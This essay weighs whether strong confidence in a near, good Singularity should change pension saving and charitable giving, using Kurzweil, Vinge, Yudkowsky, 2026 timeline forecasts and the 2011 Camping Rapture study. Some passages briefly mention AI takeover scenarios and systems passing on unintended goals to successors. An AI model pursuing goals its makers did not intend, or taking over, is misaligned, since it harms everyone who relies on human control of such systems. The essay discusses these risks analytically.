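# Whether Confidence in a Near, Beneficial Singularity Should Change Personal Plans and Charitable Giving

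## What the question is and the ideas it uses

The Singularity is the arrival of AI that far exceeds human intelligence and transforms the economy and human life. Some people expect it to come within years or a few decades and to make life far better. Economists and forecasters more often speak of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is easier to meet, because AI might change the economy that much without being more intelligent than every human.

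Suppose a forty-year-old earning $60,000 a year is 90% sure that a good Singularity will come within twenty years, before she retires at 65. She has $1,000 left over this month, which she can put into her pension, give to charity or spend. If she is right, she may never need the pension. It is also less obvious whether she should donate to a charity that treats people who are ill this year or one that works on AI. The question is what her belief gives her reason to do, supposing she really holds it. Whether the belief is true is a separate question, but how sure she is entitled to be affects how much she should stake on it.

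### Where the belief comes from

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) gave the word "singularity" its present use. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He credited two forerunners. In the 1950s John von Neumann had talked of accelerating progress leading to a "singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, arguing that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beats every human at intellectual activities will also design better machines than humans can, and those will design better ones still. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before 2000.

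Vinge claimed that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he allowed for several routes: AI proper, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, hardware progress would level off, and the runaway would never start.

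The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes the Singularity as a period in which technological change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His main premise, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that technology grows exponentially. He argues that people keep misjudging this growth because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In his models, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

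Kurzweil put the Singularity at about 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts, 2015) reconstructs how he reached that date. By his figures, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new hardware will perform at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which he estimated to be the capacity of all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he predicted, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and one year's new hardware will be a billion times as powerful as all of today's human intelligence.

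Kurzweil's arithmetic holds, but his choice of date looks arbitrary. AI Impacts found no clear reason to date the singularity to when machines have a billionfold lead over humans rather than to when they reach parity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil granted that hardware is not enough without software, but answered that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially too. AI Impacts observed that he never compared that growth with the hardware timeline to see whether the software would be ready in time.

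Neither Kurzweil nor Vinge promised a good result. Kurzweil expected people to live as long as they want, yet he called the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warned that it would also strengthen humanity's power to act on its destructive impulses. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought there might be worse ones. Even immortality, his best case, troubled him. He argued that a mind that never grows would end up repeating itself after a few thousand years, while one that keeps growing would eventually have little in common with the person it started from. Someone who is 90% sure of a *good* Singularity is therefore going beyond what either man wrote.

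Kurzweil had a word, "singularitarian", for a person who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life, so the personal question was there from his first chapter. Others took it up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson weighed the Singularity against the problems of the present in an essay of 2008, and Joshua Fox (2011), in *Planning for the End of the Era*, wrote about investment. In January 2026 it became a matter of public advice, when Elon Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement, as Fortune (2026) reported. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, answered him the same month. More replies followed when he repeated the advice in October, among them Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is ‘Pointless.’*

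### Three things people mean by the word

As Fox saw, part of the disagreement over how to act is a disagreement over what "singularity" means. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its risks, had complained that people were mixing up three separate theses under that name. He gave each thesis a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's thesis. The core claim is that technological change speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Someone who believes this expects the economy to keep its firms, owners and prices but grow much faster. She has a reason to save more, because the growth goes to whoever owns a share of it and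 wages count for less as machines take over the work. But if she also thinks the riches will reach everybody, she has a reason to save less. Accelerating change alone doesn't settle whether she should save more or less, because that also depends on who will get the money.

The **event horizon** view of the Singularity is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything so far. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue does. The strong claim doesn't quite support the conclusion people often draw from it, that plans reaching past the Singularity are pointless and they may as well spend their pension money now. If nobody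 can predict anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can predict that savings will be worthless. The strong claim also rules out being 90% sure that things will go well. One might reply that a spectator who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still guess that it will win. That seems right, but she can guess it only because she knows that Deep Blue is designed to win.

The machine's goals matter most under the **intelligence explosion**, the thesis that goes back to Good and that Yudkowsky favoured. Its core claim is Good's feedback loop, in which smarter minds build better tools for making minds smarter. The strong claim is that the loop runs away, as a nuclear chain reaction does, because each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of about the same size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 improvements,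 and then the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the total grows until physics limits it, and progress moves at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

A believer in the explosion has two reasons to act that don't follow from the other theses. The outcome depends heavily on how a fairly small group designs the first such machine, so money or work that influences the design might matter more than anything she could do with a pension. The change may also come with little warning, so waiting for clear signs before acting is risky.

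The three core claims support one another, but their strong versions tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the event horizon thesis, because the forecaster is predicting what minds smarter than hers will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion thesis, under which progress should by then be much faster than the old curve. Vinge avoided these contradictions by extrapolating hardware only up to the arrival of such AI. Practical advice needs the same care. Someone who buys technology shares because she thinks progress is predictable, but runs down her pension because she thinks nothing can be predicted, is relying on two theses whose strong versions can't both be true.

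### The four parts of the belief

Someone who says "I'm confident that a good Singularity is near" is saying that it will happen, that it will happen soon, that it will be good, and that she is confident of all three. A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Someone certain that a Singularity will happen in 2150 should plan her retirement like anybody else. Someone who thinks it is near but probably disastrous may see little use in a pension, just as an optimist might, but she is unlikely to donate money to make it happen sooner.

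A person's credence in a claim is the probability she assigns to it. The forty-year-old's 90% covers three claims together, so it is the product of three credences: that a Singularity will come, that it will come within twenty years if it comes, and that it will be good if it comes that soon. If the three credences are equal, each has to be about 96.5%. If she were 90% sure of each, the product would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. It is easy to assign 90% to all three together by mistake, because each can seem about 90% likely when considered alone.

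If the three credences are equal, the other 10% splits almost evenly between no Singularity ever, one that comes more than twenty years from now, and one that comes within twenty years but goes badly. A pension would help her in most of the futures where the Singularity never comes or comes late, but it might do nothing for her in the bad one. So on this split, her chance of needing the money is nearer 7% than 10%.

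"Near" is also imprecise. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over dates rather than a single date. Two people may both see a 90% chance of a singularity within twenty years, while one puts most of that probability on the first five years and the other on the last five. They can agree about whether to save into a pension that pays out in 25 years and still disagree about whether to start a four-year training course.

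Confidence is the only one of these ideas that describes the believer rather than the future. Two friends may both think a good Singularity by 2046 is the most likely outcome, one with 55% confidence and the other with 95%. They make the same prediction, but the first assigns nine times as much probability to its being wrong (45% versus 5%).

### One's own life and one's giving

The belief may affect the forty-year-old's personal plans and her giving differently. Her pension decision depends on whether she will need the money later and how much it would improve her life then. For the donation, she has to consider what it would do for other people that would not happen without it. She might decide that her pension hardly matters and that people who are poor today need her money all the more, since they have to live through the years before any Singularity arrives. Or she might keep saving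 out of caution and give to AI research. Three ideas from economics help with both decisions.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose her $1,000 would grow to $3,000 after inflation by the time she is 65, a return of about 4.5% a year, and that this $3,000 would be worth nothing to her after a good Singularity but its full amount otherwise. The expected value of the contribution is then 0.1 × $3,000 + 0.9 × $0, or $300. This is much less than the $1,000 she has now, so the pension seems to be the worse choice.

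It doesn't, because dollars don't measure what she cares about, which is how well her life goes. Each extra dollar improves her life less than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. They often model it by assuming that equal *percentage* rises in income add equal amounts of welfare. An extra $1,000 is a 10% rise for someone who lives on $10,000 a year and a 1% rise for someone on $100,000, so under this assumption it does about ten times as much good for the poorer person. If the futures in which she needs a pension are also ones in which she would be poor, the $300 understates what the contribution is worth to her. The same reasoning favours giving to people much poorer than she is. And if a good Singularity makes everyone rich, $1,000 saved for that world will add very little to anybody's life.

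Marginal impact is the difference that one more dollar, or one more person, makes given what others already do. It can be far smaller than the average impact. Suppose a charity spends $100,000 to treat 1,000 patients, or $100 each. A donor might expect her $1,000 to pay for ten more. But the charity has already treated the patients who are easy to reach, and the next ones cost $250 each, so her money covers four. If a government programme would have treated three of those four anyway, her donation adds only one patient. This problem is much smaller for her pension, because few other people will pay into it for her. Marginal impact can decide whether she should give to a cause that already draws a lot of money, such as AI, because another $1,000 may change almost nothing even if the cause matters enormously.

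## How sure one can be of the date and of a good outcome

People who are confident of a good Singularity have often thought hardest about the date. Suppose the forty-year-old's 90% confidence applies only to the Singularity arriving within twenty years. If it arrives, she sees an 80% chance that it goes well, meaning that the machines do roughly what people want and the world becomes very rich. If it goes well, she sees a 70% chance that the wealth reaches people who have none of their own. Her credence that she will be provided for whether or not she has saved is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. The rest consists of a 10% chance that the Singularity doesn't arrive in time, an 18% chance that it arrives and goes badly, and a nearly 22% chance that the world gets rich and she doesn't.

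Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone who splits a claim into ten steps and gives each one 90% out of habit ends up with 35%, and can make almost anything look unlikely that way. Still, adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. Eli Lifland accepted this when he helped write AI 2027, a detailed story about AI that takes over AI research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that vague statements are more likely to be true, and that he and his co-authors wanted their story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The prediction that a Singularity will come before she retires, go well and bring her a share of the wealth is also fairly detailed.

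### Different decisions need different probabilities

Suppose half of the bad 18% is extinction, which would make her savings useless, and the other half is a world of survivors who still need money. Her savings are then useless with a probability of about 59% (50% from universal plenty plus 9% from extinction), and she may need them in the other 41%. That 41% depends less on the date than on whether the riches reach everyone. If she became completely sure that the Singularity will arrive in time, her chance of needing the savings would fall only to 34%. If she stayed at 90% on the date but became completely sure that the riches will reach everyone, it would fall to 19%.

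Hastening the Singularity is worthwhile only if the outcome is good, so a donor needs to know how likely that is and whether hurrying makes it less likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off. Probabilities too small to affect a donor's pension plans can still determine whether to help hasten it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview with Toby Ord, who studies AI governance and existential risk at Oxford University. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

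The probabilities also depend on one another. Much of the confidence in an early date rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Ord thinks this probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that even a temporary speed-up would be dangerous. It might speed up work on AI systems' abilities more than work on controlling them. A system with goals its makers didn't intend could pass those goals on to the systems it helps to design. Society might also miss the chance to learn from weaker versions of the technology, as it learned from slow cars before fast ones. And a company one year ahead of its rival could end up five years ahead, which would concentrate power and make it less certain that the riches reach everybody.

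So if the forty-year-old raises her 90% to 95% because of recursive self-improvement, she should probably lower the other two figures. If they drop to 75% and 65%, the product falls from 50% to 46%, even though she is surer of the date.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

Apart from bond prices, which reflect what investors expect, the evidence on dates comes mostly from published forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revises its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the "automated coder" median of the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In August the group reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

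*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) compares forecasts of more general milestones, including one by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who disputed some of Ord's practical conclusions, gave his own dates in a reply. The longest timelines come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), a survey of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. Forecasts by users of the forecasting website Metaculus fell in between in July.

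| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Greenblatt | AI fully automates AI research and development | About 2031 |
| Metaculus users | The first general AI system exists | October 2032 |
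| Ord | AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Erdil | AI fully automates remote work | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

Part of the disagreement arises because people are forecasting very different events, as the middle column shows. A reader who commented on *The case for AGI by 2030* cited a survey in which the median expert put the automation of *all* human jobs at 2116. When two people quote dates decades apart, it helps to check first whether they mean the same event.

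Each forecaster is also very unsure. In the spring, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By July he had narrowed it to between nine months and 14 years, as Ord describes in the full 80,000 Hours interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Ord's own interval runs from three years to a hundred. He adds that the combined forecast from a survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers gave a 10% chance within four years and less than 90% within a hundred.

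The forty-year-old's 90% for arrival by 2046 is therefore close to Kokotajlo's forecast, at the short end of the range. Ord's distribution gives between 50% and 90% by then. The Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AI will pass its demanding test before 2100. If AI does pass by then, the panel gave an even chance that it will do so by 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2050 roughly 40%. If she used 40% instead of 90%, her estimate of the chance of a Singularity that looks after her would fall from 50% to 22%.

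These forecasts change quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls recording a video on why many experts' timelines had grown longer over the past year. By the time he published it, opinion was swinging back. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits that his median depends heavily on whom he has talked to most recently. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) posted his position, then rechecked his numbers and found that he had misdescribed it. I think such candour is a good sign in a forecaster, but forecasts that shift this easily are a poor basis for 99% confidence.

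### How earlier forecasts fared

Early predictions put the date too soon. Good's date of 2000 passed, and the thirty years Vinge allowed in 1993 ran out in 2023. By then language models could write fluent prose, but nobody had built a machine that outperformed people in every area. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

More recent forecasters have tended to err the other way. *Broad Timelines* reports that over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about fifty years away to about five. The passing of time accounts for only five years of that drop, so the expected date itself moved about forty years earlier. It seems to have moved slightly later since, as the July 2026 median was just over six years away. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Kokotajlo's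 earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", did better. *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a "basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed.

It is too early to judge the forecasts of the heads of the AI companies. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that in early 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two to three years. Both have a commercial interest in being believed.

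Repeatedly postponing a predicted date is a warning sign, but *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a sceptic's essay, concedes that there is no easy way to tell when reasonable adjustment becomes repeating the same mistake. One test is whether the changes are predictable. A forecaster who knows she will postpone her date next year should postpone it now. The AI Futures Project passes this test better than most, since Kokotajlo's dates have moved both later and earlier.

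People can underestimate how quickly AI will pass benchmarks without underestimating how soon the Singularity will come. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he used to think AGI was about one benchmark away, and now wonders whether there could be ten more. Researchers once supposed that a machine able to master chess would be able to do everything else, and later supposed the same about Go and then fluent English. Each time machines succeeded, people found other abilities that the machines still lacked.

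### Does ignorance mean that AI is far away?

In 2008 two writers argued about what to conclude when nobody knows how to build human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson said that, if forced to guess, he would expect it to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. His main reason came from his own field, theoretical computer science, where people can state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. Researchers would first have to answer far easier questions, and nobody could answer those either. He had also worked on AI, and thought it an exciting field with a very long way to go.

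Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. We can be confident that there is no shortcut to making a star out of hydrogen because we know what it takes, but we have no such understanding of AI. A problem feels hard to anyone who doesn't know the solution, however close the solution is. He wrote that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a hundred years off, and still looked that way when they were five years off.

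In *Aaronson on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson partly sided with each of them. He agreed that hand-coded AI seemed far away, but thought that people could reduce their ignorance by studying the subject. He expected AI within about half a century through brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer. Michael Vassar, another commenter, objected that he could think of essentially no goal that people had reached through millennia of hard work.

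Yudkowsky's reply to "centuries or millennia" is a good one, but it works equally well against confidence in a near date. He said that ignorance leaves us unable to predict the timing "one way or the other". Suppose someone knows only that AI is between five and 500 years away, and thinks it equally likely to arrive during each doubling of the wait. There are about 6.6 doublings between five and 500, and two of them (five to ten, and ten to twenty) fall within the next twenty years, so she should put the chance of arrival within twenty years at about 30%. With a range of one to 100 years, the same method gives 65%. Ignorance therefore justifies neither dismissing a near Singularity nor being 90% confident in one.

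We know more than we did in 2008, since there are now working systems and measured trends. The research group METR, for example, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Ord objects that even if this trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because exponential growth soon reaches much longer tasks. Suppose AI can do 16-hour tasks and the length doubles every six months. It would reach a month of work (160 hours) in about 1.7 years and ten years of work (20,000 hours) in about 5.1 years, so making the target 125 times as long adds only about three and a half years.

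Ord has stronger reasons to doubt that the trend will continue or that it measures everything that matters. Companies have scaled up partly by spending more and by taking chip production away from other uses, and neither can go on indefinitely. AI has improved most at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and the system can practise many times. To learn to run a café that way, it might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Wiblin, who interviewed him, could accept that extremely powerful AI might not arrive until 2035 but found 2040 or 2045 hard to believe, given how much more computing power there will be. Ord answered that if scaling hasn't produced it by 2035, that would be a reason to think scaling isn't enough.

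### Mistakes that matter for personal plans

Ord lists fourteen mistakes people make about timelines, several of which affect the forty-year-old directly. One is confusing intelligence with capability. A brilliant graduate can't run Apple because she lacks experience, relationships and trust, and Ord thinks a superintelligent machine might start out in much the same position. He guesses it could take six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job, though many copies pooling their experience might shorten this. If the machine arrives in 2038 and needs 15 years, it will reach that level in 2053, two years after the forty-year-old turns 65, so she could still need a pension even if the forecast of its arrival is right.

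Another mistake is to plan around a forecast's median and ignore its spread. A person who arranges her life around Kokotajlo's median of 2030 ignores the 50% chance he gives to a later date. But she shouldn't use the uncertainty as a reason to pick whichever date suits her. Ord compares this to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start on the earthworks in case it comes later.

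Ord also warns against choosing a plan to avoid feeling like a "chump". He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, and sees a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first. He would regret the choice if that happened, but the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it may still be the best project. Saving may likewise be the best plan for someone who dislikes the thought of having saved for nothing. Avoiding poverty at 70 is a better reason for choosing a plan, because poverty is a loss of welfare and not just an embarrassment.

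Greenblatt agrees with much of this but thinks most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on short timelines. He argues that fewer people are working on the problem now and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Ord accepts these points for many researchers but makes exceptions, such as for someone who could reach a senior government post by 2035. A donor might therefore have good reason to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would suggest. But these arguments don't make early arrival more probable, so they give her no reason to change her pension.

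### What would justify 99%

At 70% confidence the odds are 7 to 3, and at 99% they are 99 to 1, about 42 times as high. To go from 70% to 99%, the forty-year-old would need evidence about 42 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Five or six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if she is right, would be enough. But evidence about AI is rarely independent. One new model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks at once, and forecasters read each other's forecasts. Greenblatt tries to state a view close to the one he would hold without deferring to others, so that people don't defer to one another in a circle.

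She also has to allow for the chance that her whole approach to the question is wrong. Suppose her reasoning gives 99.9%, but has a 10% chance of being faulty, in which case the true figure is 50%. Her overall credence should then be about 95%. To keep it at 99%, she would have to put the chance of a fault below 2%, which is hard to defend when well-informed people disagree by decades. Ord remarks that when one expert disagrees with another, the other has the better view about half the time.

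More data might help, though not necessarily soon. The AI Futures Project said another year of evidence should narrow its forecast on average, but could also increase the uncertainty. If progress is disappointing, the probability spreads over many later years. It would help more to understand what is still missing well enough for people from different fields to agree on the remaining steps, which would be closer to the case of Yudkowsky's star.

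Even good technical evidence would only show when people *could* build AGI. Ord complains that many forecasters estimate this date when they should estimate when people *will* build it. Governments might agree on a ban, and he thinks this possibility alone gives at least a 10% chance that AGI won't exist by 2040. Anyone who accepts that figure can't be more than 90% sure that AGI will arrive by then.

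## Whether people who hold the belief act on it

The forty-year-old could tell her friends that she is 90% sure of a good Singularity within twenty years and still pay into her pension every month. She might be exaggerating, she might mean it but never have connected it with her money, or she might have good reasons to save anyway. Her friends can't tell which from what she says, and she may not know herself.

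### Believing, wanting to believe and being guided by a belief

Members of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning that Yudkowsky founded, have argued for years about gaps between what people say they believe and how they act. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Belief* starts from a parable by the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which a man claims to have a dragon in his garage. He says it is invisible when visitors ask to see it, inaudible when they offer to listen for its breathing, and permeable to flour when they suggest throwing some to show its outline. Sagan used the story to show how people protect bad hypotheses from refutation. Yudkowsky noticed that the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of his mind must expect an ordinary garage.

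The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "belief in belief". The man doesn't expect a dragon, but he thinks it right or good to believe in one. He can hardly admit this to himself, because he thinks the virtue lies in believing, not in wanting to believe. Yudkowsky adds that the man needn't ever think this in words, as long as he flinches whenever he comes close to admitting that the garage is empty.

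*Belief in belief vs internalization*, a 2010 LessWrong post, changes the story of the dragon in the garage. The neighbour now predicts footprints in flour and missing dogs, and his predictions come true. When a visitor asks to see the dragon, the neighbour crosses the street, opens the garage door and gets eaten. He believed in the dragon but hadn't internalised the belief, meaning that it didn't guide what he did. Similarly, someone may think that feeding starving children is the best use of her spare money and still buy a shirt in a sale without thinking of the children at all.

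Commenters used retirement accounts to test whether people act on the belief. One checked whether his conduct fit his main beliefs, found that it always did, and then thought, "What a coincidence, every single one?" The example of someone who was treating the Singularity as his retirement plan made him doubt this result. Another thought the comparison with the dragon was unfair, because retirement is far off and a dragon across the street is close. Someone replied that cancelling a retirement account is something a person does now.

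One commenter claimed that nobody can tell belief in belief from a failure to internalise by looking inward, because the brain is in the same state and the only difference is whether the belief is true. That seems too strong, since Sagan's man makes excuses while the neighbour makes predictions, and a friend could tell them apart by asking what they expect to find in the garage. This test takes longer with the Singularity, because even if the forty-year-old correctly predicts what AI will do next year, that wouldn't show that she really expects to be looked after at 65. Looking at what she does with her money seems quicker.

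### The followers of Harold Camping

Economists ran a test of this kind in May 2011. Harold Camping, the president of an American Christian network called Family Radio, had predicted from the Bible that on 21 May God would take the saved up to heaven, an event known as the Rapture. Everyone else would suffer five months of disasters until the world ended on 21 October. The network spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. Camping's followers said they were certain, but members of a religious group have social reasons to sound certain. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, used money to test whether the followers meant it, because a follower who believed Camping would expect to have no use for money after 21 May, either in heaven or during the disasters.

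The researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. They recruited a comparison group from a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, whose members also expect the Day of Judgment soon but hold that no one can know the date. About half of the volunteers withdrew after reading the consent form. Some people in both groups thought taking part would be too much like gambling or working on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers probably stayed out. The researchers excluded four of the 27 people from the Family Radio group: two observers who weren't members, and a mother and daughter, because the mother had approached the daughter to discuss the choice. That left 23 followers of Camping and 29 Adventists.

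Each of them chose privately between a cheque for $5 that day and a larger one payable in four weeks. They saw a picture of fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball from a bag. A participant who had circled the amount on the ball would get it in four weeks, and one who hadn't would get $5 that day. Nobody could gain by circling dishonestly, because the circles affected only whether the participant took the amount drawn, not how large it was.

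The smallest amount that someone circles shows how likely she thinks the world is to carry on. Suppose she is perfectly patient and values every dollar equally. If she thinks the prophecy has a 50% chance of coming true, she needs $10 later to give up $5 now, because she sees only a 50% chance of being able to spend the $10. If she thinks the prophecy has an 80% chance, she needs $25.

The median Adventist was willing to wait for $7. Of the 23 followers of Camping, 22 refused every sum up to $500, and the other would wait for no less than $200. To estimate the followers' confidence from these answers, the researchers assumed that they were as impatient as the median Adventist, for whom a dollar in four weeks was worth about 71 cents now (5 ÷ 7). On that assumption, a follower who preferred $5 now to $500 in four weeks saw at most a 1.4% chance of being able to spend the $500 (5 ÷ (0.71 ×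 500)), and so was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. By the same calculation, the follower who would wait for $200 was about 96.5% sure.

Augenblick and colleagues also varied the financial cost of holding the belief, by giving some participants a 50% chance that their choice would count and others only 6%. This made no visible difference. They concluded that the followers were sincere and that the cost didn't affect their belief, at least in the short run. Their explanation builds on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worthwhile because the reward is so great if he exists. If only complete faith earns salvation, a person who already finds the prophecy fairly plausible has a reason to become certain of it, even though she will manage her money worse. Someone who finds it implausible has more to lose and stays a sceptic. This would explain why the researchers found hardly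 anyone in between.

The blog post *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) took the result to mean that such groups "really mean it, at least in the experimental context". That qualification matters because the stakes were lower than $500 suggests. If the draw went ahead, a participant who accepted every sum above $5 would receive about $79 on average, about $74 more than one who refused them all. With a 6% chance of a draw, the expected loss from refusing was less than $5, and with a 50% chance it was $37. A person with only belief in belief might give up that much to avoid admitting a doubt, especially if she thought she could lose her salvation by doubting. The researchers wondered whether the followers would have passed up $5,000 or $500,000, but ethics rules prevented them from offering such sums.

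Other evidence suggests that many followers did expect the world to end. Newspapers reported that some had run down their bank accounts or wound up their businesses, and several participants told the researchers that they were making similar decisions. Sagan's man has his excuses ready before anybody opens the garage, but these believers came up with theirs only after the deadline had passed, which suggests that they had expected the prediction to come true. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun, the moderator of an online forum for believers posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that daylight saving time might allow another hour. New dates kept appearing until 23 May, when Camping announced that a *spiritual* judgment had taken place.

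### The Millerites

The Adventist church grew out of an earlier failed prophecy. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected the Day of Judgment in 1843, then by 21 March 1844, and finally on 22 October 1844. Fox writes that many of them sold their possessions before the last date, but gives no source or number. The historian Richard Kyle, whom Augenblick and colleagues cite, describes the Millerites as "quite sober and unmarked by fanaticism", but mentions reports that they were willing to make very costly financial decisions as the dates approached. Some Millerites probably gave up property, but these accounts don't show that most did, so they are poor evidence of how often believers act on their beliefs.

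Fox also thinks that selling up made no sense, because money would be as useless as land once the world ended. That is true only if the seller keeps the cash. A Millerite who sold her farm in September could have paid her debts, fed her neighbours or printed warnings before the day came. When a belief makes saving pointless, it can also make spending and giving more urgent for someone who cares about other people.

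### What Singularity believers have done

The evidence about people who expect a Singularity consists mostly of single cases. In 2011, Fox reported that the employees of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted to make superhuman AI safe, had no retirement savings plan and were working to improve the chances of a good outcome. He took this as a sign that they meant what they said. As a research associate of the institute, he was in a good position to know the facts, but the lack of a retirement plan is ambiguous evidence, since many small charities offer no such plan and people can save without one.

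The institute later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In an Atlantic article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) reported that the institute's president, Nate Soares, puts no money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. This is better evidence because it includes his reason. But Soares expects a catastrophe, so although his case shows that a person can act on a belief in a near date, it doesn't show what people who expect to become rich will do.

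Kurzweil, who expects abundance, founded FatKat, a hedge fund that used algorithms to try to beat the market. Fox infers that Kurzweil doesn't think future abundance makes saving worthless. The fund fits his thesis of accelerating change, just as his strict health regime fits his hope of living to see the Singularity. But running a hedge fund can pay well whether or not the Singularity comes, so it is weak evidence of how confident he is.

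Soares saves nothing for retirement and Kurzweil ran an investment fund, and each acted consistently with his own view. No one could tell from their finances alone which of them was more confident that superhuman AI is near.

Most people's savings probably don't reflect any view about AI. *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about doing the most good with money and careers, says that most people don't consider when advanced AI might arrive as they decide how much to save, and that some who do have suggested saving more. *Rational retirement plans* argues that superintelligence will probably arrive within twenty years, so money set aside for longer than that will return almost nothing. This advice, like Musk's, doesn't show what people who hold the belief actually do.

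The LessWrong post *What hardcore singularity believers should consider doing* suggests a harsher test than a pension. To find out whether the institute's staff "really and truly" believe, it proposes seeing whether they would at least seriously consider castration. The post cites a small study in which castrated men lived 14 years longer on average, and argues that someone who expects to live for thousands of years if she reaches the Singularity should give up a great deal for a better chance of getting there.

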